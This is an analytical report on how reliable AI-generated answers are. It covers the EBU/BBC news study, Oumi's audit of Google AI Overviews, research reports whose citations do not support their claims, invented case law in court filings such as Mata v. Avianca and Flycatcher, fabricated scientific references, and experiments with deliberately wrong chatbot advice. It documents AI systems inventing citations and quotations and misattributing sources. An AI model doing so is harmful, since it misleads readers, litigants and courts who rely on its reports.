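The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) relied on 271 journalists to judge whether the sources cited by AI assistants supported their answers. The journalists worked at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries and in 14 languages. Each broadcaster put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and were not chosen to make the assistants fail. Some broadcasters added local questions, which brought the total to more than 3,000 answers, but the main percentages come from the 2,709 answers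 to the shared questions.

The journalists rated each answer without knowing which assistant had written it. They judged its accuracy, sourcing and context, how well it separated fact from opinion, and whether it wrongly attributed views to the broadcaster. A problem counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader or had a similarly serious effect. At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, appearing in 31% of answers, compared with 20% for accuracy problems.

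Results for the four assistants show that sourcing quality and factual accuracy can differ widely. The last column gives the share of answers with significant factual inaccuracies, calculated from the report's raw counts. It excludes misquotations, which the journalists rated separately.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Significant factual inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
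| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini had by far the worst sourcing but the fewest answers with serious factual errors. Without Gemini, the overall rate of serious sourcing problems drops from 31% to 18%. Missing links were part of the problem, as 42% of its answers had no link to a specific page. In 54%, it used a phrase such as "according to RTVE and other sources" but linked to a different publisher or to nothing. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers.

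The wording of the test may have contributed to this problem. Every question began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, such as "Use NPR sources where possible." The EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini responded to this instruction by naming the broadcaster without finding its articles. Most people who ask a chatbot about the news give no such instruction, so the 72% figure may not reflect what they would have seen.

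Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had significant problems with its accuracy. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity altered a union leader's words and attributed two other quotations to sources that did not contain them. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. The low refusal rate fits the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe.

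The headline figure should be read with caution because the journalists were judging how AI systems used their employers' work, and those employers are pressing regulators and AI companies to act. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. Differences in language, in the amount of material each broadcaster has online, and in how strictly the journalists judged could each explain some of that range. However, project teams checked every significant issue for clear evidence, and many of the failures, such as a link to an article that never existed, leave little room for opinion.

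The only comparison over time uses the BBC's own set of AI answers, in which the share with significant issues fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025. Between the two rounds the BBC switched from paid to free versions of three assistants, which would tend to raise the second figure, but the second round also had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which are hard for assistants, and that would tend to lower it.

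The EBU announced in its press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No repeat seems to have followed so far. In July, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still relied on the 2025 results. The same article reports that 10% of people use chatbots for news, citing the Reuters Institute's annual survey. The previous year's survey found 7%.

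Wrong attribution can also harm the publisher. In separate BBC research, which the EBU and BBC summarise, 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. People held both the AI company and the news brand responsible. A broadcaster can therefore lose trust over an error that its journalists didn't make and that it may never learn about. Just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately.

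### Google's AI Overviews: right answers with weak support

At the request of the New York Times, the start-up Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews in October 2025 and February 2026. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes the method. A program entered questions into Google from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues also used. It took a screenshot of each overview and collected the passages behind its links. Oumi then used GPT-5 to check whether the overview answered the question correctly, and its own model, HallOumi++, to check whether the cited passages supported each claim.

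The Times reported 4,326 searches. Oumi could assess support in only 1,609 of them, because it kept only overviews whose links all pointed to specific passages that it could find. The results for overviews written by Gemini 3 were:

- 91% answered the question correctly.
- 39% (630 overviews) answered correctly and had support for every claim.
- 52% (842 overviews) answered correctly but included at least one unsupported claim.

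Oumi calls only the 39% "trustworthy", which is a strict standard. The average overview made three claims, and one unsupported claim was enough to fail it. Of the individual claims, 67% had support. HallOumi++ can also label a claim as common knowledge or an inference, but Webb does not break down the unsupported claims by label, so a harmless remark may count the same as an invention.

Oumi also had something to gain from the result, since it offers a platform for building AI models and Webb's article promotes both the platform and HallOumi. To check HallOumi, people at Oumi reviewed its judgments on 25 accurate overviews and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. With so few overviews, the true error rates could easily be several percentage points higher.

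Webb also acknowledges that Google's model may have seen more than the passages its links highlight. A claim that fails Oumi's test may have support further down the same page, so 67% is probably too low an estimate of how often the whole page supports a claim.

A Google spokesperson told the Times that the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on a smaller version that Google corrected. This answers the first complaint but not the second. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that OpenAI built SimpleQA from questions that at least one AI model had failed, which makes errors more likely than in everyday use. It also notes that Oumi did not test how often people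 would find the right answer from ordinary search results.

Press reports made the most of a change over time, and here the figures need correcting. According to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times article, the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% under Gemini 2 to 56% under Gemini 3. In Oumi's own chart, these are shares of all answers, including the wrong ones:

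| Share of the same 158 searches | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 11% | 6% |
| Correct and fully supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with an unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |

The shares of correct answers that lacked full support are about 42% (37 of 89) and 60% (56 of 94). In the larger set of 1,609, the share for Gemini 3 is 57% (842 of 1,472). The Times was therefore right that more than half of the correct answers lacked full support, but its 56% figure is not a share of correct answers.

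The comparison also covers only the 158 searches for which Oumi had usable overviews from both periods. If the two periods are treated as separate samples, the 14-point fall in fully supported answers has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The fall is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Google can also give different answers to the same question seconds apart, which may explain some of the change.

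The Times calculated that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, but it applied the error rate to all of Google's searches, more than 5 trillion a year, as if each one produced an overview. TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%* reports that only 18% of searches did in browsing data Pew Research Center collected from 900 US adults in March 2025. At that rate, the estimate would fall from about 50 million an hour to about nine million. It would be lower still if everyday questions are easier than those used to measure the error rate, and higher if overviews have become more common since March 2025.

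In two of the newspaper's examples, the links failed to support the answer in different ways. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, the overview answered 1987, although the museum opened in 1986. It cited a Facebook post that gave no date, an imprecise travel blog, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. Anyone who opened all three would at least have become suspicious. In the other example, the overview said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame. It linked to the Hall of Fame's own website, where a reader would have found him listed.

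### More searching, less support

Long research reports make far more claims than a search summary, so they give readers more to check. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models search the web and write such reports. A program split the reports into sentences and matched each sentence to its link. It then applied three tests:

1. Does the page open?
2. Is the page about the same subject as the sentence?
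3. Does the page support the facts in the sentence?

A language model judged the second and third, after the researchers had calibrated the third by reviewing 50 to 100 judgments by hand.

For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of links worked. The eleven commercial models also cited a relevant page at least 80% of the time. But the share of claims that the cited sources supported ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, and was only 24% for the open-weight model OSS-120B. Sources supported 48% of GPT-5.4's claims, though all of its links worked.

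The paper describes a setup of 130 questions, but the models' completion rates, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, fit 30 questions per model. If each model got 30 questions, the figures for Pixtral Large, which completed the task 16.7% of the time, come from five reports.

Onweller and colleagues call the third score "factual accuracy", which is misleading. A claim fails if the page contradicts it or doesn't mention it, or if the judge is unsure. The score is a reasonable measure of support as Rashkin and colleagues define it, but not of truth. The paper doesn't report how many failures were contradictions, so readers can't tell from it how often the reports misstated what their sources said.

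Two features of the method may also have made support look rarer than it was. For the relevance test, the judge was given only the first 5,000 characters of a page, roughly 800 words. The paper does not state whether the same limit applied to the support test. If it did, a fact halfway down a long article would count as absent, producing high relevance and low support, much like the paper's result. The program also applied a link at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence without its own link. If the link was meant only for the last sentence, the earlier ones would count as unsupported.

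Neither feature is likely to explain the whole result. Commercial models ranged from 39% to 77% under the same procedure, although they may have cited pages of different lengths. *DeepTRACE*, an audit presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, used a different approach and found a similar range, with citation accuracy of 40% to 80% across AI search engines and deep research agents. It used a model as judge after validating the model's agreement with human raters.

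Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls (requests to search or open a page) that two of the models could make. The table shows the share of claims with support.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Throughout, more than 92% of links worked and led to relevant pages. Because each model was compared with itself, the drop in support is better evidence that more searching reduces support than the differences between models are. The cause is less clear. Onweller and colleagues think that a model with many sources starts attributing facts to the wrong ones. More searching may also lead to longer passages under a single link, or to longer documents, and either could lower the score because of the features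 of the method described above. The drop is much steeper for GPT-5.4 than for Claude, so it is too early to generalize about its size.

A longer report can contain more supported claims than a shorter one even if a lower percentage of its claims are supported. For example, with invented totals of 10 and 100 claims, a short report with 79% support has about 8 claims that a reader could confirm from the links, and a long one with 17% support has 17. But the long report also has 83 claims that the reader could not confirm, mixed in with the others and looking the same.

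### What a link tells a reader, and how often readers open one

A link in an AI answer is good evidence that a page on the subject exists, but much weaker evidence that the page supports the claim. Cited pages supported 67% of claims in Oumi's test and mostly between 40% and 80% elsewhere.

In Oumi's data, confirming that a source supported a claim would have given a reader only slightly more reason to believe the overview's main answer. Of the supported claims, 94% came from overviews that answered the question correctly, compared with 88% of the unsupported claims. The gap might be wider on questions that Google gets wrong more often, and Oumi checked the main answer, not the truth of each claim. Still, support is useful mainly because it lets a reader judge the source, which requires opening it.

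Checking an answer's sources can be a lot of work. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of four AI search engines, collected 2,848 answers to questions about politics, health and the environment. Answers with links in the text had nine on average. At a minute per link, checking one of these answers would take about nine minutes.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (August 2026) found that people clicked a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, or roughly 126 clicks across 12,593 searches. Its figures match those Pew had already reported from March 2025, so the behaviour is not new. When there was an overview, people were also less likely to click an ordinary search result (8% of visits, compared with 15% without one) and more likely to end their browsing session on that page (26% compared with 16%). Overviews appear more often for some kinds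 of search than others, but the differences remained after the researchers controlled for features of the query.

People say they would click source links more often than they do. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports an Ipsos survey for the AOP, a British publishers' association, which has an interest in the traffic that links bring. Only 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one link to a news or media site in an answer, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. These are shares of people, while the 1% is a share of visits in which someone clicked, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, the gap is large enough that stated intentions are a poor guide to how much people check.

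The 1% also leaves out other ways to catch an error, such as opening an ordinary search result, asking again elsewhere, or already knowing the subject. Most searches matter too little to be worth checking. Researchers have tested separately whether showing sources makes people less likely to accept a wrong answer. In the Yo-Yo Ma example, the correct information was one click away, but at the rate in the Pew data, about 99 visits in 100 would have ended without that click.

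## Invented case law in court filings

Few people open the links in an AI search answer, but the opponent and the judge both have good reason to look up the sources in a court filing. Lawyers in the United States argue largely from earlier decisions, which they usually cite by their place in a published series. For example, "908 F.3d 49" means page 49 of volume 908 in a series of federal appeals decisions. A model that guesses at birthdays can also guess at these references, and a guess looks exact because it has the same format as a real citation.

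The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The plaintiff's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief citing at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the plaintiff's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. This summary comes from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database started in April 2025 by Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches law and data analysis in Paris.

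### How a lawyer's citations lost a client's case

A much costlier case, *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, ended in February 2026. The toy company Flycatcher had sued a group of sellers, including Affable Avenue, in a New York federal court for trademark infringement and for fostering the sale of stolen goods. According to Judge Failla's opinion, Affable Avenue's lawyer, Steven Feldman, filed a brief in June 2025 asking the court to dismiss the claims. Two days later Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, emailed Feldman a list of errors. At least thirteen of the cases in the brief did not exist, and eight real ones did not contain the words Feldman quoted.

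MacMull gave Feldman a day to withdraw the brief. Feldman replied that he had given up an expensive research subscription and could no longer verify some citations, and asked MacMull to check the next draft. MacMull refused and wrote to the court.

When Judge Katherine Polk Failla demanded an explanation, Feldman sent one that compared lawyers to the scribes of Ashurbanipal's libraries. He promised to set up "database reconciliation procedures," and Failla commented, "Most lawyers simply call this 'conducting legal research.'" His explanation also contained a new false quotation. He attributed words to *Mata v. Avianca* that came from a law firm's web article about that case.

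In August, Feldman submitted another brief, which cited *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C.*, a case that does not exist. The two references he gave for it lead to a criminal appeal and a dispute about pet shops. He had meant a real *Himmelstein* decision, which he and other lawyers in the case had already cited correctly.

Failla struck Affable's filings and entered default judgment against it, so the company lost without a ruling on its arguments. She objected to Feldman's repeated refusal to verify what he filed, not to the use of AI in legal research. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) dates the decision to 5 February and suggests that the client's remedy would now be to sue its lawyer for malpractice. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that, in what appears to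 be the same case, the judge later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the AI use.

### What the count of cases measures

Charlotin's database grew from 129 cases around May 2025 (The Decoder, *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*) to about 712 by the end of that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). Charlotin listed 1,398 in early May 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), published on 23 November, reports the latest figure of 2,334.

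The same article reports that cases declined during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, but decisions can take months to reach the database. If the quarterly figures go by date of decision, 944 of the cases in the total are from before 2026. The database held only about 712 of those when the year began, so late additions would have raised the older total by about a third. It is too early to be sure of a decline, because the third quarter would need to grow by only 16% to match the second.

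The database covers court decisions, not filings. Charlotin includes a decision if the court discussed the use of AI in more than a passing reference and found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database omits invented cases that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer withdrew before any judge wrote about them.

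If judges become more vigilant, the number of decisions that discuss fake citations can therefore rise even as fewer briefs contain them. Suppose, hypothetically, that people file 10,000 briefs with fake citations in one year and judges discuss 5% of them in decisions, for a total of 500. If people file 8,000 such briefs the next year and judges discuss 10%, the number of decisions rises to 800. The number can also fall while the problem grows, because judges who have grown used to fake citations may disregard them without comment.

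An entry also doesn't always mean that the court punished someone. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October 2026 and found that only 116 of 587 US entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction. Many of the others record a warning or an order to explain.

Charlotin told Robert that he did not think there were "that many cases, all things considered". That is fair for the known cases, given that US federal courts alone had 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025. Nobody knows how many fake citations have gone unnoticed.

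### Who files them

Most known cases involve people who represent themselves. *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, a Stanford analysis by Pfefferkorn, found 160 entries from self-represented people and 114 from lawyers or their staff in US data downloaded in October 2025. A year later, Vaquill counted 885 and 587. Both groups had grown about fivefold, so the proportions had barely changed.

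The British pattern is similar. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) provisionally classified 64 of his 100 entries as involving people without a lawyer and 18 as involving lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these shares do not establish which group makes more errors. That would require knowing how many filings each group prepares with AI.

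Pfefferkorn identified 129 firms and government offices behind the 114 cases. Half were lawyers working alone, and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. But Pfefferkorn also describes the US legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so much of that 90% may reflect how common they are. Large firms have more people to check a brief and better access to paid databases, which probably helps them catch invented cases, but two firms with more than 1,000 lawyers, K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, were also on the list.

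Sometimes the person deciding the case misses the error. In *Payne v. State*, the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court's order in May 2026. Charlotin lists both a prosecutor and a judge in the case as having relied on hallucinated material. A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award in April because the award relied on authorities that did not exist.

### Faults that a lookup can catch, and faults that it can't

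A citation to a case that does not exist is the easiest fault to detect. A false quotation from a real case is harder to detect because the checker needs the text of the opinion. A real case that does not support the claim is the hardest for a human reader to detect, because the reader has to understand both the opinion and the argument. An AI answer has the same fault when it includes a working link to a page that does not state what the answer claims.

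In March 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit found more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations in briefs about a city's fireworks show. eDiscovery Today's *Vast Conspiracy Accusations Lead to Severe Sanctions in AI Hallucinations Case* (2026) quotes the opinion, *Whiting v. City of Athens*, as stating that many of the cited cases did not exist, did not contain the quoted words or did not support the point they were cited for.

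A Delaware case shows how the third fault can remain after a correction. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a lawyer, after learning that the quotations in his brief did not exist, removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. The court ordered him to pay $2,500. He chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees.

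Software can find many of these faults. In the Princeton article *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson divide them into five kinds. They built a test of 1,300 excerpts, mostly from real appeals briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, and inserted faults of each kind. They let GPT-5 search legal databases and the web before judging each citation.

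| Fault | What a checker needs | Share GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A list of decisions | 100% |
| The reference leads to a different case from the one named | A list of decisions | 97.1% |
| The quoted words are not in the case | The opinion | 82.6% |
| The case does not support the claim | The opinion, and an understanding of it | 84.0% |
| The page number is wrong | The opinion with its official page numbers | 18.2% |

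Feldman's *Himmelstein* citation belongs in the second row. A program that checked only whether "908 F.3d 49" exists would have passed it, because that page exists in the criminal appeal.

GPT-5 did badly on page numbers because free databases often leave them out. It caught slightly more misrepresented cases than false quotations, which seems to contradict the order of difficulty above. But the gap is small, and faults that researchers insert may be easier to spot than subtle exaggerations in a real brief. The table also doesn't show how often the model flags correct citations. A court would need to know this, because a checker that flagged every citation would score 100% on each row and be useless.

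The original briefs were written before chatbots existed, but the model found more than ten typing errors in their citations, including a reference to volume 216 that should have been to volume 276. A failed lookup is therefore weak evidence that someone used AI. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) points out that the court in *Whiting* did not expressly find that AI had produced the false citations. The court held that lawyers must read and verify every citation, regardless of how they obtained it.

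### Research tools that retrieve real cases

Companies such as LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell AI search assistants that draw on a legal database. This should make wholly invented cases rarer, though the assistants can still misstate real cases.

Varun Magesh and colleagues found in *Hallucination Free?* (2025) that AI legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Pfefferkorn lists the products as Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, which the researchers tested alongside OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and AI has improved a great deal since, so the figures are a poor guide to what these companies sell today.

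More recent evidence on legal products is less direct. Charlotin's database includes three US decisions from late April 2026 in which lawyers had used tools from these two companies. One involves Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel and a single invented case. The other two involve LexisNexis products, with three invented cases in one and seven in the other. These decisions show that fake citations can still reach a court when a lawyer uses a specialist tool, but they don't establish an error rate. Some lawyers also use several tools and may not know which one produced the fake citations. Charlotin has also compared vendors' past and present advertising. Most overclaimed about hallucinations and later backtracked, at least implicitly, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026).

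More recently, Liu and colleagues gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked the roughly 8,000 citations they produced. The early GPT-4o models made far fewer errors than GPT-3.5, but the improvement did not last, and GPT-5.1 hallucinated 6.57% of its citations. This rate can't be compared directly with the 17% to 33%, which describes whole answers rather than individual citations. With about ten citations per draft, as in this experiment, a 6.57% error rate means about half of all drafts will contain at least one error if the errors fall independently. Errors probably cluster in certain drafts, which would lower that share, but newer models also cite more cases per document, which would raise it.

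The results for free models seem to conflict with Charlotin's view that better AI explains the recent decline. Both could be right, since newer models have replaced GPT-5.1 and many lawyers pay for better ones.

Stronger models also make mistakes that no citation check would find. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes research by the legal AI company Harvey on AI-written briefs. Even the best models sometimes conceded points the client did not need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside.

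### Why the duty to check has not been enough

Lawyers already have to verify what they file. Under Rule 11 of the US federal rules, the lawyer who signs a document is responsible for it. The American Bar Association also issued a formal opinion on generative AI in July 2024. By Vaquill's count, US entries involving lawyers still rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by early October.

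Lawyers file invented cases partly because they don't know that AI tools can be wrong, which was true in many of the cases that Pfefferkorn read. Heavy workloads, especially in small firms, and the price of legal databases also contribute. Feldman blamed a lost subscription, and the lawyers in *Mata* had only limited access to federal cases. Cost is a weak excuse for a lawyer. Feldman, for example, could have found the right *Himmelstein* in his own earlier letter to the court. Cost is a better excuse for people who represent themselves, because they may have no way to read an opinion behind a paywall.

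Checking also takes away much of the time that AI saves. If a brief has 30 citations and it takes ten minutes to read the relevant part of each case, a full check takes five hours. At GPT-5.1's error rate, a lawyer would have to check about 15 citations to find each invented one, and seeing so many correct ones makes it tempting to stop. In a New York appeal with 23 fake citations, the lawyer argued that 90% of his citations were accurate. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that the court was unimpressed and imposed a $5,000 sanction for the hallucinations.

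Much of the harm falls on people who never used the tool. Affable lost its case because of its lawyer. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in an appeal against a murder conviction, as The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports. Opponents spend hours looking for cases that don't exist, and they or their clients pay for that time unless the court orders reimbursement. Judges and their staff then repeat the search, which a federal court in Indiana called an "enormous waste of judicial resources".

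### What courts have tried

Courts most often respond to a lawyer's fake citations by issuing a warning or ordering a fairly small payment. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000. These figures include both fines and opponents' legal fees. The largest, $110,204, came from an Oregon case in which the court found that deleting the fake cases but keeping the statements of law attributed to them was a cover-up.

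Penalties for similar conduct vary widely. In *Whiting*, the two lawyers had to pay $15,000 each, plus the other side's legal fees for the appeal and double costs. In the Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, the majority only reminded a lawyer to take care after he or she filed a brief with what a dissenting judge called "an astonishing number" of erroneous citations, according to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*. In Canada, a lawyer had to pay $31,150 in costs in June 2026. An expert told Law Times that this was the highest figure in the country so far (*Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO*, 2026).

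Several courts have said that they would have been more lenient if the lawyer had been honest sooner. The prospect of leniency gives lawyers a reason to correct an error once someone finds it, which reduces the harm, but less reason to look for errors before filing.

Some courts require lawyers to confirm that they have checked their citations. In January 2026, according to Charlotin, a federal judge in Georgia ordered a lawyer to attach to every future filing a sworn statement that he had personally checked all citations and quotations. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change to a state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, considered a general certification rule for AI but rejected it.

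A certificate mainly repeats the promise a lawyer already makes by signing, so it will do little to stop someone who signs without reading. It may still help those who did not know that AI invents cases. A Montana court went further in January and ordered a self-represented plaintiff to file a paper copy of every source he cited. To comply, he would have to find each case, which would usually expose an invented one. Even this can fail, since the lawyers in *Mata* submitted copies that ChatGPT had written.

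Automatic checks are cheaper. The non-profit Free Law Project, where Hicks works, offers a free lookup for single citations and a service for developers that checks a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. Hicks says the lookup only establishes whether a case exists, and someone still has to read the case. Liu and colleagues suggest that courts run similar checks when a document arrives, so that clerks can raise problems before a judge or opponent spends time on them. They also want courts to provide free access to all opinions, because quotations can't be checked without the original text. If courts adopt only the simplest check, fake cases should become rare in filings, and a larger share of the remaining errors will be real cases that do not support the argument.

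### Invented references in scientific papers

Scientific papers have the same problem on a larger scale, and their authors face no opponent whose job is to check their references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large online collections and estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were hallucinated, a figure the paper describes as conservative. The audit checked the references directly, so unlike Charlotin's count, it does not depend on someone having complained. The invented references were spread thinly across many papers and were more common among small teams and early-career authors. They disproportionately credited men and scholars who were already prominent. Preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of them, so later researchers and AI systems that draw on the literature can reuse the rest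 as if they were real.

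## Experiments in which people were given wrong AI answers

Court records contain only the false citations that somebody noticed, and click data can't show whether a reader who ignored the links believed the answer. To measure how often people accept wrong answers, researchers need to know in advance which answers are wrong. Several teams have therefore built assistants that give wrong answers on purpose and compared people who used them with people working alone.

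### How the experiments isolate overreliance

An ordinary chatbot is more likely to be wrong about obscure questions, which its users might also have got wrong without help. Experimenters can separate the effect of wrong answers from the difficulty of the questions by choosing at random whether the assistant answers each question correctly. The same question then appears with right advice, with wrong advice and with no assistant. If people do worse with wrong advice than they do alone, the advice caused the drop.

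The experiments use four main measures:

- The following rate is the share of answers that match the assistant's advice. Researchers calculate it separately for right and wrong advice, and perfectly appropriate reliance would give rates of 100% and 0%.
- Accuracy is the share of questions that people answer correctly.
- Confidence is how sure people say they are, usually on a scale from 0 to 100.
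- Suspension of judgment is the share of questions to which people reply "I don't know" or nothing. It is the human counterpart of a model's abstention.

### Puzzles with a chatbot that is wrong half the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each has a wrong answer that comes to mind at once and a right one that takes some thought. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

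In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could open a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the model give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. People opened the chat for just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

The 79.8% covers only questions for which people opened the chat. It also counts people who would have given the same wrong answer without help, since the wrong advice was the answer people are most tempted to give. Accuracy is a better measure of the advice's effect. The table gives accuracy for this experiment and for a later one with 450 people, described below.

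| Group | Alone | With right advice available | With wrong advice available |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Later experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Later experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. That average includes the questions, about half of the total, for which people never opened the chat and so never saw the advice. If the advice made no difference on those questions, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the rest.

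People with the chatbot were also more confident, averaging 77%, compared with 65% for those working alone. Those who happened to receive more wrong advice were not noticeably less confident than the rest.

Shaw and Nave then tested whether time pressure changes this behaviour. A limit of 30 seconds per puzzle reduced the accuracy of people working alone from 46.9% to 32.6%, but it barely changed how often chat users followed wrong advice (74.6% without the limit, 72.3% with it). The limit mainly hurt those who rejected the advice, about two-thirds of whom replaced the chatbot's wrong answer with another one.

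Payment and feedback together had a larger effect. In the later experiment, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other group, and followed right advice slightly more often. The experiment didn't test payment and feedback separately. Feedback may well explain much of the effect, because people learned from it that the chatbot made mistakes. Outside a laboratory, a person who accepts a wrong answer may never find out.

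Payment and feedback also improved people's own reasoning, so wrong advice still lowered their accuracy by 19 points compared with working alone. In the group without payment or feedback, it lowered accuracy by 12 points. The difference between these two losses could be chance, but there is no evidence here that the loss was smaller for people who received payment and feedback.

Trust in AI was the strongest personal predictor of whether people accepted a wrong answer instead of correcting it. Across all the experiments, people whose trust was one standard deviation higher had more than four times the odds of accepting a wrong answer. Those odds were about 63% lower for people who scored one standard deviation higher on a two-minute intelligence test, and about 54% lower for people with a greater liking for effortful thinking. These are correlations, because researchers can't randomly assign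 people a level of trust or intelligence.

### What happened to "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied whether people still admit ignorance when an AI answer is available. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that rarely appear in online text and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got nearly all the questions wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

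Three results stand out, each from a different part of the data:

- Accuracy was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it, across the groups that had no money at stake.
- The share of "I don't know" responses was 44% without AI and 3% with it in one experiment. In the others, it started lower, at 17% to 36% without payment, and fell to between 1% and 6%.
- Average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it in the one experiment that measured it, again without payment.

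People with AI advice answered more questions but got fewer right. The wrong advice therefore filled gaps in their knowledge and also replaced right answers that some of them would have given on their own.

Some groups earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". Under this rule, as with a penalty of L = 1 for language models, a person should answer only if they are more than 50% sure. The table shows results from an experiment that restated the rule with every question. The last column is what remains after the other two.

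| Group | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| With AI, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| Alone, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
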